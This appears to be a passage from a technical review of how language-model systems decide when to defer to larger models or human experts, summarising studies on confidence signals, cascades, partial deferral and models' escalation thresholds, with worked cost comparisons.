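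Agreement in meaning avoids both problems. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) has several models answer the same question and measures how similar the answers are in meaning. If the answers agree, the system returns the one with the highest score. Otherwise, it passes the question to a larger model. The tests covered translation, summarisation, question answering and reading comprehension, with models of 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Agreement was a better sign of reliability than token probabilities, and the systems matched or beat the large model's quality at 40% of its cost.

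This method needs no training, which is convenient when the next step is a larger model. When the next step is a person, the similarity score must be converted into a probability using graded answers before it can be compared with the nurse's 0.65. Agreement also fails when the answers share a mistake. For example, if every model learned the same outdated dosage, all ten replies will repeat it.

A third option is to have a model check the answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared four versions. One prompts for a number, and another does that five times and averages. A third asks whether the answer is correct and reads off the probability of the next word:

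$$p=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

The fourth averages this figure over five passes in which parts of the network are randomly switched off.

They tested these signals with a 1-billion-parameter model that could pass questions to an 8-billion-parameter one. They measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, relative to using the larger model for everything. When the small model checked itself with the yes-or-no question, the result was between 4% and 14% worse than that baseline on all four question sets. Checking takes the larger model much less computation than answering, since it writes almost nothing. When it did the checking, the result was 118% better than the baseline on easy school science questions and 38% better on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions, the closest of the four to what a hospital would need, the result was no different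 from the baseline, within the noise.

A model's internal activations can give a better estimate of its confidence than the probabilities it writes. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to find spinal disorders in written MRI reports. The probabilities in its answers had an expected calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a small classifier trained on the activations behind the same answers. About 95% of the labels were negative, so both figures mostly describe easy negatives. On a measure that gives more weight to the rarer predictions, the errors were 0.23 for the written probabilities and 0.08 for the classifier. Only someone who runs the model themselves can use its activations.

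### Cascades that end with a person

A **cascade** tries a cheap decision-maker first and moves on to a more expensive one when the first seems unreliable. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade has a small model, a larger model and a human expert. It calibrates its confidence signal on only 100 graded answers. It first replaces each score *p* above one half with log(1/(1 − *p*)), which separates the very high scores that language models often produce, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimates the probability that an answer is right and gives a standard deviation for that estimate.

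If the small model's estimated accuracy is below a threshold, the larger model answers. If the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate is above another threshold, the human answers. This second test measures uncertainty about the model's accuracy, which is different from low accuracy. The second threshold starts at 0.05. If the larger model's accuracy on some kind of question is estimated at 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02, its answer goes out without review. If the estimate is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the question goes to the human.

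The experiments used the answer key in place of a human. The penalty was 1 for an error and 0.1 for passing a question to the human, so with a perfect human the system should defer whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If the human is right only 70% of the time, that threshold drops to 60%. A system built for the perfect human would still defer on questions the model gets right 80% of the time, raising the average penalty on those questions from 0.2 to 0.4.

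Over 1,000 test questions, with thresholds that the system adjusted as it went, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three of the four question sets. The fourth, from US medical licensing exams, showed no clear gain. As printed, the objective that adjusted the thresholds counts every question passed to the human as one without a correct answer, so the penalty for asking is 1.1 instead of 0.1. If the code does the same, the system learned to avoid the human. The questions were all multiple-choice, so this experiment also avoided the problem of grading free-form answers.

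### Escalation in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple second model to predict when a language model's decision about moderating online content is wrong. Its inputs include token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the answer was one of two special labels. One label means that the evidence is insufficient, for instance because a video frame is unclear, and the other means that the moderation policy doesn't cover the case. The researchers suggest sending cases with the first label to senior reviewers and using cases with the second to improve the policy, since another reviewer can't resolve a gap in the policy.

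The language model had to answer with one of four numbers, which makes token probabilities easy to use and avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. Letting the model reason in text before answering made it more confident and worsened its calibration, so the reported results are from runs without that reasoning.

On English texts, the researchers compared the learned predictor with simpler signals, such as the margin between the two most probable answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on a test set with 150 errors. The number of errors caught is reconstructed from the published scores, and the last column gives the total cost of the missed errors and all the reviews.

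| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Published cost | Missed errors plus reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Margin between top answers | 331 | 117 | $132 | $207 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 |

The learned predictor is clearly better than the margin, because it catches nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But the published formula gives a credit for each error caught, even though a caught error has already dropped out of the count of missed ones. Without this double counting, the predictor reduces the total penalty by about 7% compared with always trusting the model, not the 70% that the published figures suggest. The reduction is small because Bachar and colleagues set the penalty for a review at about 64% of the penalty for an error. A review is therefore worthwhile only if the model is wrong at least 64%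 of the time, and it was wrong on 71% of the items that the predictor escalated.

Even this 7% depends on reviewers never being wrong. If they were wrong on one in ten of the 148 items, the total cost would rise to $131, more than it would cost to trust the model every time. The gains were also less consistent on a second data set of short videos in 12 languages, where the predictor saved nothing over the simpler signals for three of the nine language models.

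### Passing on only part of an answer

A reply can be mostly right and still contain one bad sentence. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) describes two ways to defer only part of an answer. One is token-level deferral, in which a rule decides at each position whether the model or the expert supplies the next token. The model then continues from the mixed text, so an early correction can prevent later errors. The rule is trained by applying to each token the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used to fit a deferral rule to an already trained classifier, and the loss is consistent here for the same reason.

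In one-time deferral, the rule picks a single point in the answer from which the expert writes the rest. The expert does the whole task if that point is the first token, and the model does if it comes after the last. Each possible point acts like a separate expert in the multi-expert problem, and as in that problem, having more options can make the rule worse. It did worse when it could choose any position than when it chose from a coarser grid.

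The researchers tested both on one-sentence news summaries of up to 20 tokens. The small model and the larger "expert" were versions of the same language model. They plotted the summaries' error, measured by ROUGE-1, against the number of tokens handed over, and compared the area under this curve with the area for random deferral.

| Method | Improvement over random deferral |
|---|---|
| Whole summaries, seven methods | −0.3% to 0.4% |
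| One-time, learned | 2.4% |
| Token-level, by the model's confidence | 5.1% to 5.5% |
| Token-level, learned | 7.6% |
| Best possible | 15.5% |

Choosing which whole summaries to hand over worked no better than choosing at random. The figure for one-time deferral is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs. A second test involved planning a short route through 50 cities, with an optimisation program as the expert that completed the model's partial route. Learned one-time deferral improved on random deferral by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best whole-route method.

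These gains depend on an expert that can supply a single token with a fraction of the work of writing a summary, which a person can't do. A nurse who is asked for the ninth word of a reply must read the question and the first eight words, and will be asked again a moment later. A person's effort depends much more on the number of interruptions and the amount of reading than on the number of words written. One-time deferral is closer to something a person could do, such as finishing a half-written letter, but someone who continues a draft may also accept its mistakes.

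Replacing the larger model with a person removes other advantages. A developer can run a larger model on every training question and so have all its answers. The larger model's answers are of similar quality at any hour, and it is usually better than the small model on nearly every kind of question, which is why the semantic-agreement system can defer without estimating the expert's accuracy. A nurse is better than the small model on some questions and worse on others, so the system must estimate the nurse's accuracy as well as the small model's. However, a nurse can phone the patient for more information.

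### Sending guidance with the question

A language model can also output reasons to accompany the cases it passes to a person. Strong and colleagues' system outputs the top reason for a diagnosis, the top reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. It defers the cases whose probability is closest to one half. The researchers trained its 13-billion-parameter model on answers in this format generated by a 70-billion-parameter model, after discarding those that contradicted the human annotations or were illogical.

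The 20 participants in the pilot study were researchers with a biomedical background who were not specialists in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 test cases on which the system was least certain, about 5% of the total. They first read the report and gave their own answer. If it differed from the model's, they saw the model's guidance and could change their answer; otherwise they moved on.

Every participant was more accurate after the guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. With the Serengeti photographs, by contrast, seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate on deferred images. In the Oxford study, participants committed to an answer before seeing the model's and got reasons on both sides that they could check against the report. Either difference could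 explain the better result.

Participants never get a second look at cases that they and the model both get wrong. If each is right on 60% of the 30 cases and they err independently, that is about five cases. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without guidance, so part of the improvement may come from learning that a second reader disagreed. Although the guidance was free text, the graded answer was a yes or no.

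### What language models do without training

Many developers skip the steps above and let the model decide whether to act or ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make this choice. In their framework, if an error is *R* times as bad as asking a person, the model should ask when its probability of being right is below 1 − 1/*R*, which is 75% when *R* = 4.

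This formula treats the human's recorded preference as the truth, so the person can't be wrong. With the nurse's figures, it would set the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.65. No person answered any of the escalated cases, and the assumption that one would have answered correctly fits some of the four main tasks better than others. It fits well for predicting which of two films a user would rate higher, because the user knows. It fits less well for loan approvals and for judging whether crowd workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, where another person might decide differently. It doesn't fit at all for predicting whether a hotel guest will cancel, because the recorded truth is what the guest did, and a hotel manager who received the case wouldn't know that.

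Each prompt stated how accurate a simple rule is for that kind of case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the point at which each model escalates half the time. The last column of the table shows the value of *R* for which that point would be the best threshold.

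| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A value above 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even for predictions that are certain to be right. The prompts gave no costs, so neither a high nor a low threshold is inherently a mistake. The problem for developers is that the threshold is unstated and unpredictable. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same family but differ by 38 points, and the difference between the larger and smaller model runs in the opposite direction for the two Qwen models. A company that switched models to save money could unintentionally change how often its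 staff are consulted.

The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was close to its real accuracy (80% versus 78%), but the error ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty as it does to a stated accuracy, which nobody can check directly.

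Telling models that the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking helped some of them but not others. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best policy.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy statement only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Plus longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by *R* and comparing the result with 1. The model then made the right decision almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its decisions at *R* = 4 were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The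 training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to judge whether its answers were right. A hospital would still have to calculate the model's accuracy from graded answers and add the nurse's accuracy to the formula.

### Relying on an imperfect partner

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (October 2026), Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a language model works with a partner who, like the nurse, makes mistakes. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The prompt states the rules by which the partner, who is not a real person, succeeds or fails, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every step.

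The table shows how often seven models chose it. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best first action gives a slightly worse immediate result but shows how good the partner is.

| Model | Best action, single decisions | Best action, all three decisions | Chose to learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
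| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |

One of the 15 scenarios involves two advisers who each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Online deferral systems face the same exploration problem with a new radiologist. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Yet in seven related scenarios where it could buy the same information as an explicit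 audit, it did so every time.

Most models also checked too much. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was not to test the partner's work. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested it anyway in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one case, the test cost 0.30 and lowered later losses by only 0.046 on average. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision. A nurse working with such a model would have many answers double-checked for no benefit.

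Some of these errors could come from misjudging the partner, so Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios with the exact probabilities of each possible state of the partner written into the prompt. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Even with a perfect estimate of the partner's accuracy, the language models did not reliably make the right decision when they had to make the comparison themselves. A deferral system can instead make this comparison with a few lines of ordinary code.
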